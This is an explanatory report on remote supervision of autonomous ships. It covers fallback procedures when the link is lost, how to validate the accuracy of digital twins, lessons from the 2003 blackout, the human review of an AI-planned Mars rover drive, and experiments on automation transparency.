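In his first example, the ship is in mid-ocean with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, so it might as well continue on its course for a while and wait for the link to return. In his second, it is in a busy shipping lane in the English Channel. It could check for vessels coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then anchor or use its thrusters to hold position. Meanwhile it would broadcast recorded radio messages and hoist signals to warn other ships. In both cases the software on board makes the final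 decision.

This flexibility makes the ship safer but harder to follow from shore. A ship that always stops will be near its last reported position, although a half-knot current would carry it more than 900 metres in an hour if it doesn't anchor. If it always continues, it will be somewhere along its planned route. But where a ship goes to reach a minimum risk condition depends on the traffic it detects, which the operator can't see.

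The operator therefore needs to know the rule before the link fails. The display could state the current version, such as "If contact is lost, continue for 5 minutes, then leave the lane to the north and anchor", and mark the intended anchorage on the chart. When the link fails, the display can start a timer from the last confirmed contact, so the operator knows which part of the procedure the ship should have reached. Without this, an operator might ask other vessels to keep clear of an area the ship has just left.

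### What the international code asks for

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, covers such procedures. Under the code, every autonomous ship should have an operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits that includes where it may sail and what connectivity it needs there. If the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The designers should define how the ship enters this state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and all of this should be testable.

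A fallback state resembles Porathe's minimum risk condition, except that the designers choose it in advance. A ship can have several, perhaps one for open sea and another for a shipping lane. Under the code, designers should assess the risk of each and show that it does not make the situation worse.

Whether a lost link triggers a fallback state depends on how the designers define the envelope. If the envelope allows the ship to sail for ten minutes without contact, a two-minute interruption is only what the code calls a degraded state, and the ship can carry on. If it requires constant contact, the same interruption sends the ship into fallback. Two ships that comply with the code could therefore behave differently in the same outage, and an operator who supervises both needs to know how each will respond.

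The code is more specific about security. If a ship loses communication after a security incident, it should enter an appropriate fallback state and stay there until someone restores secure communication and control. If an attacker compromises the remote operation centre, the ship should enter fallback or another location should take control. The centre should also have a separate way to cut its connection to the ship.

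IMO also wants the ship to be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, and lists this among the events that should raise an alert. But if a failed link caused the fallback, the notification can't arrive by that link. A second, very simple channel could carry it, since a message with the ship's position and the number of its fallback state would fit into a few dozen bytes. If that channel fails too, the operator can rely only on the rule they learned beforehand.

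Under the code, remote operators should also be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions at all times. When the link is down and nobody is on board, no one can take over, so human control depends entirely on what people decided before the voyage.

None of this is binding yet, because IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument for cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the committee plans to start work in December 2026 on a framework for gathering experience with the code, adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

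Those dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. It also records the view that the work so far doesn't cover connectivity and network governance well enough, and that network capacity needs to be analysed. The code's chapter on connectivity calls for a link with adequate bandwidth, reliability, resilience and delay, but what counts as adequate depends on each ship's design and the national authority that approves it.

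### Link failure on a river

A ship on a river has less room and less time. Schipper and Hijdra (2025) assessed what could go wrong when an operator ashore steers an inland vessel in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*. They did the study at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, for the national waterways authority. They identified 11 risk areas and call one of them, a total failure of the data connection, a critical concern "unless proven otherwise".

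When the connection fails, the ship is "not under command", the term for a vessel that can't manoeuvre as the rules require. It will probably still be moving forward under power, and it may be turning. Schipper and Hijdra assume that a competent person on board would need at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and gain control. At 15 kilometres an hour, a ship travels 750 metres in three minutes.

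They conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse throughout remote navigation, unless the ship can automatically hold a safe position or track long enough for someone to take over. A track pilot, which steers a vessel along a preset line, isn't enough, because it can't detect and avoid other vessels, bridges or locks. The operator ashore also shouldn't have a button that ends remote control instantly, because on a ship that can't hold a safe position or track on its own, pressing it would have the same effect as a failed link.

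Schipper and Hijdra have little evidence on how often links fail, which they acknowledge by treating the risks qualitatively. They observed remote operation on board and ashore, held a meeting with experts and analysed data from a 96-metre freighter on the Rhine. The data showed several orderly handovers between ship and shore, but the ship had been under remote control for only about seven hours in five months, too short a time to establish how reliable a connection is. The three minutes are also an assumption, although they are close to the 2.9 minutes that captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed in an emergency.

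The coastal ship has one advantage over these river vessels because it steers itself. If the link fails, it loses its supervisor, but its collision avoidance still works. It might therefore meet the Dutch condition for an empty wheelhouse, but that condition assumes that someone on board will take over after a few minutes. An uncrewed ship has no one to take over, so its fallback has to remain safe until the link returns or a crew arrives by boat.

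Schipper and Hijdra also describe how to make a total failure less likely. The ship they observed had three independent data channels, with at least two available at any time. They suggest that two channels together should be able to carry all the data. One channel alone should be able, for a short time, to carry the essentials: satellite position, rate of turn, radar, speed, and the controls for propulsion and steering. Once only one channel remains, the people in charge should end remote navigation.

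This gives the operator some warning before the display stops receiving data, but only if the display shows how many channels are working. The picture looks the same with two channels as with three, even though the ship has lost its reserve. IMO's code gives the loss of redundancy as an example of a failure that should raise an alert. When only one channel is left, the system drops the camera images to save capacity. The display should show that it has done so, so that the operator doesn't waste time looking for a broken camera.

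Channels are independent only if they don't share a weak point. Three mobile networks won't help if their antennas use the same power supply, or if a steep valley blocks all three. Schipper and Hijdra therefore want providers to survey the coverage on every waterway where they intend to steer ships remotely. The results could go on the operator's chart, so that the operator can tell a brief loss of signal in a known gap from one in a place where the link has always worked.

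### When the link comes back

The first message after an outage should contain the ship's current position, mode, plan and list of detected vessels. Records from the outage can follow. If the ship instead sends its stored messages in order, the display shows old data as if it were current. On a link that can carry twice the normal flow of data, a ten-minute backlog takes ten minutes to clear, and the display lags until then.

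When the link returns, the ship's measured position will rarely match the estimate. If the symbol jumps to the new position, an operator who was looking elsewhere won't notice that the estimate was wrong. If the software moves the symbol across smoothly, the chart shows the ship passing through places it never visited. Showing both positions for a while, joined by a line, avoids both problems. A short summary can report what changed: "Contact lost 14:02, restored 14:06. Ship slowed to 6 knots at 14:03. Now about 500 metres behind estimate. Two new vessels nearby."

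Outdated orders are more dangerous than outdated position data. An order that the operator sent as the link failed may have reached the ship, been lost or be waiting in a queue. A turn to starboard that was right at 14:02 could lead to a collision at 14:06. Every order therefore needs an expiry time, after which the ship ignores it, and the ship should report which orders it received and carried out. Approvals should also expire, because the operator based them on traffic that has since moved.

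When the link returns, any copy of the decision software ashore should replace its forecast with the ship's current state. The ship should never adopt the copy's plan to bring the two back into line, because the ship has been measuring its surroundings while the copy was only estimating them.

The ship also shouldn't leave its fallback state at the first message that gets through. A weak link may return for a few seconds and fail again, and a ship that reacted each time would keep stopping and starting in front of other traffic. Designers could require a minute of steady contact, followed by the operator's confirmation. Under IMO's code, when command passes to or within a remote operation centre, the new master (the person responsible for the ship) should first have enough time to understand the situation. The same pause makes sense after an outage. If the operation centre suffered a security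 breach, the ship should resume contact only after someone has checked that the centre is secure.

Under the code, the ship should keep its records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what it did and how its software made decisions. If the operation centre also records what was on the operator's screen, investigators can work out both where the ship was and what the operator believed at each moment of the outage.

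## Checking the twin's accuracy and using it to check plans

When contact returns after an outage, the operator's chart can show both the position the twin estimated and the position the ship measured. The distance between them shows how accurate the estimate was. By collecting many of these comparisons, the operation centre can work out how far to trust the next estimate, and whether the twin is good enough for the harder job of testing a plan before the ship carries it out.

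### Accurate enough for which decision

Fidelity is how closely the twin matches the asset in the respects a decision depends on, so a twin can have enough fidelity for one decision but not another. A 100-metre error in the coastal ship's position hardly matters for choosing which harbour should send a tug, but it is too large for approving a pass at 200 metres.

*Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin* (Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) states that fidelity "cannot be assessed in general", only for particular scenarios and a particular purpose. It gives the example of a twin that warns crane operators of collisions. A simplified model may move the tip of the crane through the right positions at the wrong speed. It can still show whether the crane will hit a wall, but not whether it will hit a second moving crane, because that depends on when each crane reaches the same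 point.

A digital twin's realistic appearance is no evidence that it is accurate. In a ship's twin, a graphics program draws the hull from its shape and colours, while a separate motion model calculates its position. Replacing a plain triangle with a lifelike ship, waves and a wake does not correct any position errors.

Engineers can check realism, in a more useful sense, item by item. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a twin of the UK's en route airspace, uses "accuracy" for closeness to recorded data and "fidelity" for how realistically the twin represents the airspace. It divides fidelity into completeness, resolution and plausibility. On the operator's chart, leaving out all kayaks would be a failure of completeness, showing a tug and the barge it is towing as one symbol would be a failure of resolution, and showing a ship sailing across land would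 be a failure of plausibility. Measuring the average position error would not detect any of these failures.

### Recording forecasts before correcting them

To test the twin's accuracy, engineers first choose what to measure. For the crossing encounter, this might be the ship's position 60 seconds ahead, the passing distance and the moment the turn begins. As with the age limits, each quantity needs a tolerance, or acceptable error.

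The twin then has to store each forecast before newer data can alter it. A useful record includes when the twin made the forecast, how old its data were, what time the forecast was for, its stated error, and which software version produced it. When the forecast time arrives, the centre compares the forecast with the ship's measured position.

Storing the forecast first matters because each new measurement pulls the twin towards the asset. Suppose the twin forecasts a position 450 metres from the ship's actual position. A Kalman filter that gives the new measurement a weight of 90 per cent will move the symbol to within 45 metres of the ship. A twin that jumps to each new measurement would show no error after the update, even if its motion model predicted the wrong direction. Agreement after correction shows that the data arrived, but it is very little evidence of how well the twin will forecast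 the next minute.

The measured position also has to be accurate enough to test the twin. A shore radar that can misplace a vessel by 130 metres can't confirm a claimed error of 20 metres. Ideally, the measurement should come from a source the twin doesn't use.

Some forecasts will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the motion model. For example, the operator might order a turn 20 seconds after the twin forecasts a straight course. Engineers could exclude such cases or rerun the forecast with the order included. They should decide which before they see the results, because it is tempting to excuse every large error afterwards.

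*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a formal procedure for testing twins of computer networks. Engineers choose metrics and tolerances that suit the intended use and decide in advance which runs count as failed. They then run the same test on the network and the twin at the same time, collect the results with a single script, and report whether the twin met the tolerance for each metric. The comparison covers whole distributions, so a twin that gets the median delay right can still fail on the slowest 5 per cent of messages.

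Past voyages provide more data, but pooling them is risky. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) points out that the outputs in historical records depend on the time, the system's state and sometimes the actions people took. For the ship, forecasting a harbour approach under a pilot's orders tests the twin differently from forecasting in open water. The twin's average accuracy across both would depend mainly on how many of each the records contained.

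Engineers need to repeat the test whenever the ship, its software or its surroundings change. A new propeller, a heavier cargo, shallow water or an updated planner can invalidate an old result. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a twin of a car-parts production line that Overbeck and colleagues test continuously. When the twin's error exceeds a set threshold, they update the model with new parameters.

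On a supervised ship, automatically updating the twin could hide a fault. If weed on the hull has slowed the ship by half a knot, the twin's speed should be updated to match. But if the ship turns slowly because its rudder is sticking, an update would make the twin turn slowly too, removing the mismatch that might have warned the operator. The display should therefore report any large change in the model's parameters, and an engineer should look for the cause before accepting the change.

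### When a stated error is too small

Suppose the twin states a typical error of 20 metres for its 60-second forecasts, and the stored forecasts turn out to have a typical error of 45. "Typical" here means root-mean-square, the square root of the average squared error. To compare the two figures, engineers divide each error by the error the twin stated, square the result and take the average:

ratio = average of (actual error ÷ stated error)²

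If the stated errors are right, the ratio should be close to 1. Here it is 45² ÷ 20², or about 5, so the display understates the errors. A ratio well below 1 would mean the twin is more accurate than stated, which is safer but can make the operator keep ships farther apart than necessary.

Larger position errors make the chart less reliable. Suppose the display draws a band along the track, from 40 metres behind the ship's symbol to 40 metres ahead of it. If the error along the track follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, the ship will be inside the band about 95 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 45 metres, the ship will be inside only 63 per cent of the time, and an operator who assumes it is always there will be wrong more than a third of the time.

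Chance can also push the ratio away from 1. With 50 independent forecasts, a twin whose error estimates are correct would have a ratio between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases. With only five, the ratio could reach 2.6. One-minute forecasts made one second apart are not independent, because they share 59 of their 60 seconds. An hour of sailing therefore yields at most 60 separate forecasts, even if the log contains 3,600.

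A single ratio can hide where the errors come from. In this invented set of 100 forecasts, the twin does better than it claims on a steady course and very badly in turns:

| Condition | Forecasts | Typical error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady course | 90 | 10 m | 0.25 |
| Turning | 10 | 140 m | 49 |
| All | 100 | 45 m | 5 |

The twin should state a small error on a steady course and a much larger one when a turn is likely, and engineers should calculate the ratio separately for each. Raising the stated error from 20 metres to 45 in all conditions would bring the overall ratio to about 1, and the twin would seem to pass. But the ratio would still be almost 10 in turns, when the operator most needs the forecast.

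The direction of the errors can also help identify their cause. If the ship is always about 45 metres ahead of its forecast, the ratio is the same as if the errors were scattered in all directions, but the cause is probably simpler. At 12 knots, a ship covers 45 metres in about seven seconds, so it would make sense to check the clocks and the allowance for delay before the motion model.

### Comparing whole recordings

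Forecast errors show how well the twin predicts one moment. Muñoz and colleagues compare behaviour over a longer period by aligning a recording from the asset with one from the twin. Each recording is a series of snapshots, taken at regular intervals, of the properties that matter for the twin's purpose.

The engineer first sets a maximum acceptable difference for each property, usually two or three times the accuracy of the instrument that measures it. Two identical snapshots score 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 as the difference approaches the limit. An algorithm adapted from one biologists use to compare DNA then pairs the snapshots to get the highest total score, keeping them in order. It can leave a snapshot unpaired, which creates a gap. Opening a new gap lowers the total score more than extending an existing one, so a missing piece of behaviour tends to appear as one long gap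 instead of many short ones.

The result consists of the percentage of snapshots that match and the average and largest differences between the matched ones. The average is useful for purposes such as estimating energy use, but the largest difference matters more for a machine that must avoid collisions.

Muñoz and colleagues tried this on a lift in a university building, comparing its measured acceleration with a commercial simulator's. At first, the algorithm lined up the long stretches with no acceleration but missed two of the four peaks that showed the lift starting and stopping. The lift was changing speed only about 10 per cent of the time, so the stretches with no acceleration dominated the score, and the team had to reduce their weight. Recordings from a ship would have the same problem, because hours of straight sailing could outweigh the few minutes of turning that an operator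 cares about.

After that adjustment, 94 per cent of the snapshots in one run matched. The team then added false bursts of acceleration to the lift's recording. The share of matches fell to 75 per cent, but the average and largest differences stayed the same, because the method calculates them only from matching snapshots. A supplier who quoted only the average difference could make a twin that missed a quarter of the lift's behaviour look as accurate as before.

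The team suggests treating anything below about 90 per cent as a failure and anything above about 95 per cent as generally good, but leaves the final thresholds to the user. Two of its other tests show how much the result depends on conditions. One compared two models of a heated box with the real box. The other checked whether a cheap robot arm could follow a model's movements, so it tested the physical machine rather than the model.

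| System | Condition | Matching snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Heated box, simple model | Heater on 3 s, off 2 s | 86–89% |
| Heated box, simple model | Heater on 30 s, off 20 s | 72–77% |
| Heated box, detailed model | Heater on 3 s, off 2 s | 89–92% |
| Heated box, detailed model | Heater on 30 s, off 20 s | 97–98% |
| Robot arm | Simple, slow movements | 91–92% |
| Robot arm | Picking up and moving an object | 78–79% |

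The detailed model of the box is accurate when the heater switches slowly, but its accuracy is doubtful when the heater switches quickly. A certificate that covered only the slow test would mislead anyone running the box on the fast setting. The arm copied slow movements well, but in the harder task it stood still for long periods because it couldn't react in time.

The method Muñoz and colleagues use has a drawback for remote supervision, because it can give a high score to a display that runs late. It matches snapshots by their content, not their timing, because someone had started the lift by hand and the two recordings didn't begin together. Suppose a display shows everything a ship does correctly but ten seconds late. In a ten-minute recording with one snapshot a second, 590 of the 600 snapshots could still match, a score of 98 per cent, although the ship is always 62 metres from its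 symbol. The delay would appear only as a gap at each end of the alignment. Engineers can prevent this by treating time as one more property with its own limit, an option the team mentions but didn't use.

The comparison also needs a twin that runs from the same starting point as the asset, without corrections from new measurements. The method works on finished recordings, so it can't be used to warn an operator during a voyage. *Towards Measuring Digital Twins Fidelity at Runtime* (Muñoz, Troya and Vallecillo, 2024) adapts it to check the most recent snapshots at regular intervals and look for anomalies while the system is running.

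### What assurance guidance asks for

A shipping company that buys a twin will rarely run all these tests itself, so it needs some assurance that the supplier has. DNV (2023), a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, offers guidance in its recommended practice DNV-RP-A204. The document covers a twin from first concept to daily operation and sets requirements for both the twin and the organisations that build and maintain it. DNV wrote the first edition with the engineering company TechnipFMC for the oil and gas industry.

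DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* explains that the practice's work processes and technical requirements depend on how critical the twin's application is. A summary in OMAE's *Digital Twin Applications to Offshore Systems*, a conference session programme, adds a scale of sophistication that runs from descriptive twins through diagnostic and predictive ones to full automation. The summary also lists data quality and cyber security among the requirements.

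A twin can move up this scale without looking any different. A chart that shows the ship's last reported position only describes the ship. Once the software extrapolates that position during an outage, it is predicting, and the company should ask for evidence of how accurate its forecasts are. The company should also ask for this evidence when it starts using a training simulator to approve real manoeuvres.

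The framework for UK airspace is more specific about measurement and calls for metrics with thresholds. It links its checks to the Gemini Principles, British guidelines that require a twin to use data of appropriate quality. Because the airspace twin predicts a range of possible flight paths instead of a single one, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* also includes a check of whether the predicted range resembles the range of real flights. The comparison of 20 metres with 45 is the same kind of check for a ship.

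DNV's document is a recommended practice, so a company has to follow it only if a contract or an authority requires it. No general standard could determine whether 45 metres is acceptable in a particular crossing, so the company has to work that out from its own operators' decisions and write it into the contract.

### A mismatched model and silent alarms in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of the north-eastern United States and Canada, an area with about 50 million people. In the hours before it, one control centre's model no longer matched the grid, and another's alarms had stopped working without anyone noticing, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

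The model belonged to the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability for utilities in the region. Its state estimator combined measurements from the grid with a model of which power lines were in service, and calculated the voltages and flows everywhere else. It normally ran every five minutes. A second program used the result to work out what would happen if a particular line or power station failed.

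At about 12:15, the calculated flows differed widely from the measured ones. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the model. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results by 13:07. He had switched off the five-minute schedule to find the fault, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the schedule, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had gone out at 14:02, and the model still showed it as in service. When an engineer suspected this line, a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was working. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in service until about 15:29, when the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04,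 two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

According to the task force, the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on the part of Ohio where the blackout started. It mattered only because the model was wrong about it. The estimator's results didn't fit the measurements, which revealed that something was wrong, so MISO's staff were left without a picture of the grid rather than with a false one.

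The operators at FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, were worse off. Their alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 and produced no further alarms, and it had no alarm for its own failure. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, so the operators could still have found evidence of trouble by searching through many displays. They didn't know they needed to, because a screen without alarms normally meant the grid was fine.

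The main server failed at 14:41. A backup took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff hadn't asked the control room whether the alarms worked, and they first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42.

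At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy about a brief failure on a major line. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. That line and two other major lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41, each after touching an overgrown tree. The companies were beginning to understand the danger by about 15:46. By then, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

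The investigators later built a model of the grid and spent thousands of hours adjusting it until its voltages and flows matched recordings from more than 1,500 places. In this model, the grid could withstand any of some 800 possible failures just before the first major line went out at 15:05. Immediately afterwards, two of the failures they tested would have loaded several lines beyond their emergency limits. MISO needed only the correct status of one line, not a model this accurate, which nobody could maintain for a grid that changes every minute.

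A remote operation centre needs to check simple facts about the ship as carefully as it checks the twin's motion model. A twin that models both engines as running when one is under repair will forecast badly, however well it handles waves. The centre also needs to test its alarms from end to end. The ship can send a harmless test alarm every few minutes, and the software ashore can warn the operator if one does not appear on the screen. After a repair, the technician should ask the operator whether the test alarm has arrived, because a server can show every program as running even when the one that handles alarms is frozen.

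### Checking a drive before sending it to Mars

Operators can also use a twin to check an automated system's plan before the asset carries it out. This matters most when they can't intervene once the plan is under way. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so by the time engineers see it heading for soft sand, it may already be stuck. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and was never freed.

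Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each drive of the Perseverance rover as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude chose the waypoints instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude analysed images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous route around the hazards.

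Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then checked the plan by running the commands through a twin of the rover and reviewing the route themselves.

The engineers used the twin to verify more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to JPL, they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a wider check that also covered the drive, in which the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The two accounts can both be true. Neither JPL nor Anthropic explains how many of the variables concerned the ground.

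The one correction that Anthropic describes came from the engineers' own review. Images from ground-level cameras, which the AI model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than the AI had. Anthropic calls the changes minor. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless JPL means only the images from orbit.

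That correction shows why the number of variables is a poor measure of how good a check is. If the twin's map has firm ground where Mars has loose sand, the software can calculate half a million values and get every one that depends on wheel grip wrong. Calculating more values from the same map would not fix the error, though a single photograph from a better angle might.

The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. During a drive, its onboard navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* explains that this lets the rover depart from its commands when it meets an unexpected hazard. The engineers therefore couldn't check the exact path beforehand, because it hadn't been chosen yet. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several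 possible paths from moment to moment, on a height map based on data it collected during the drive. The engineers can use this animation only after the drive, to find out why the rover chose one path over the others.

NASA describes the planned and actual routes of the second drive as "very closely matching" in the image taken from orbit. This is encouraging, but it covers only one successful route, compared by eye. The 500,000 predicted values would allow a much stricter test. If JPL stored the twin's predictions of tilt, wheel slip and motor current, engineers could compare each with the rover's later telemetry, as the operation centre compares stored forecasts with a ship's measured positions. Neither account includes such a comparison.

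The accounts also come from the organisations that ran the demonstration, including Anthropic, which sells the AI model. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve the time needed to plan a route. This is a forecast, and the actual saving will depend on how much human review each route still needs.

### What a passed check leaves open

A twin of the coastal ship could simulate the planned turn before the operator approves it. The check should show whether the ship is too heavily loaded to turn as quickly as the plan requires. It won't show a vessel that neither the ship nor the twin has detected, and it covers only the plan as it stood when the check began.

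The check is also of little use if it repeats the planner's calculation. Suppose the planner and the twin both use a turn rate of one degree a second, but with its present cargo the ship manages only half that. After a 30-degree turn, the ship will be about 45 metres closer to its old track than calculated. The planned turn will still pass the twin's check, and the matching results will look like confirmation. The twin needs a motion model that engineers have tested separately against the ship's recorded turns.

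*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that in a simulated task of sorting and placing instruments, an average of 97.5 per cent of placements passed validation, with a tolerance of six centimetres. The figure comes from only eight records, and all the checks took place inside the simulation. The paper acknowledges that several checks can accept the same error if they share a biased simulation, and that only physical comparisons can reveal plans that pass in simulation and fail in reality.

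Operators most need to know what share of approved plans then fail, and estimating that share takes many trials. After two successes in two drives, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is still 78 per cent. A hundred successes in a hundred drives would lower it to about 3 per cent. JPL's engineers have more evidence than those two drives, since they use the same simulation every day, but most of that experience is with routes that people planned.

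Checking a plan is more useful when it is tested under several conditions. The program that MISO was missing in 2003 calculated the effect of losing a line, whatever the cause, so it could have warned about the next failure without modelling the trees that lines might touch. A ship's twin can similarly rerun a planned turn with the other vessel slowing down, speeding up or turning towards the ship, and with the rudder responding late. If the turn is safe only when the other vessel holds its course, the operator should see that condition beside the "approve" button.

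## Testing whether operators oversee better with the display

A ship's operator can miss a crossing vessel even when the digital twin locates the ship to within a few metres and simulates every turn correctly. To find out whether the display helps operators notice trouble sooner, researchers have to record what operators do while using it.

Most of the relevant experiments concern transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them, about half from the military. Each compared automation that showed less of its workings with automation that showed more. Showing more tended to help, but the benefit depended on the participants' job.

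In six experiments, participants judged proposals from the automation. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and none found a change in workload. In five others, participants supervised the automation and could step in, with moderately positive results. In the remaining six, participants only watched, and the one experiment that measured performance found no difference.

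A remote operator does all of these jobs. Answering a ship's request for approval resembles the tasks in the first group of experiments, which provide the best evidence. But the operator mostly watches between requests, and there is very little evidence for that part of the shift.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no professional background in the task, typically students or local residents. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. The studies reported their statistics so differently that the reviewers could not combine them into an overall effect size.

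### Awareness is not the same as feeling aware

Researchers usually measure situation awareness, mental workload and performance. Many measure awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest vessel is and what it will do next. The experimenter can then check the answers against the simulator's record.

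In a simpler method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness. One experiment in the review used both methods and found a benefit from transparency only with SAGAT. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

A company choosing a twin should therefore be careful with user ratings, especially if the display extrapolates positions.

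### Navigators and the collision avoidance display

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the layered display that draws a ship's planned track over a radar picture. In the experiment, which comes from van de Merwe's thesis, 34 navigators interpreted what an autonomous collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four levels of transparency varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

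More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. However, when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed understanding at every level of transparency, except that with more transparency the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

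The navigators took longer but did not report a higher workload, perhaps because they read the extra information at a comfortable pace. The delay matters little while the other vessel is still far off, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. The navigators' task was to understand the system, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stepped in at the right moment.

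Madsen and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested their own transparency layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, using SAGAT to measure situation awareness. The layers did not improve awareness at every one of the three levels, and the researchers noticed that participants tended to make decisions passively.

That tendency is worrying in a supervisor, whose main contribution is to disagree when the system is wrong. A clearly drawn plan gives operators something to check, but also a ready-made answer. The different tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since participants asked to interpret a plan have to think about it, while those handling traffic can accept it without much thought.

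### Where transparency failed in a control room

The most realistic tests took place in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments run there with licensed operating crews. In the first two, the automation managed individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). In the third, it carried out whole procedures while the crew watched and intervened if necessary.

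According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, the transparent version in the first two experiments showed automatic activity beside the component concerned. It also had dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and announced what the automation was doing. In the third experiment, an automated agent performed a cold start-up of the plant. The transparent version added two displays showing the agent's current step, its past and upcoming actions, and any alerts. Without these displays, the crew had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

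| Measure | Automation of components (experiments 1 and 2) | Automation of procedures (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

In the second experiment, crews reported better awareness when announcements included both what had failed and why, but not when they included only what had failed. For a ship, "Slowing to 6 knots because of a rudder fault" would probably be more useful than "Slowing to 6 knots".

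The third experiment is harder to explain. The reviewers suggest that the crews lacked the capacity to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. This fits the results fairly well, because the crews detected fewer deviations than before, whereas displays that were merely useless should have made no difference.

Separate displays can't fully explain the loss of the benefit, though, because the earlier experiments also used some. Crews in those experiments may have benefited because they could also see the automation's activity beside each component. They were also running the plant themselves, so information about a controller could immediately affect what they did next. Crews in the third experiment mostly watched. That experiment changed the kind of automation, the crew's role and the placement of the information together, so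 it can't show which change removed the benefit.

A follow-up study could settle part of this by showing the agent's next steps on the ordinary plant displays. If the crews then detected deviations as well as before, the placement was probably to blame.

Remote supervision of the coastal ship is more like the third experiment than the first two, because the collision avoidance system plans and carries out a complete manoeuvre while the operator watches. The positive results from the 34 navigators show that transparency can still help with this kind of automation, at least when people are trying to understand it. Their display drew the plan on top of the radar picture they were already using. This is a reason to draw the plan on the main chart rather than in a separate twin window, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

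A popular model, used in eight of the 17 reviewed experiments, offers limited guidance. In this model, an agent reveals first its goals and actions, then its reasoning, and finally the outcomes it expects. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that researchers had turned these levels into displays inconsistently, even within a single design. Performance did not always improve as the model predicted.

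They also describe one study's effects on awareness as small but report them as 0.6 to 0.7 in η², the share of the variation in the results that an effect accounts for. Effects of that size would be very large, so the correct figures are probably 0.06 to 0.07.

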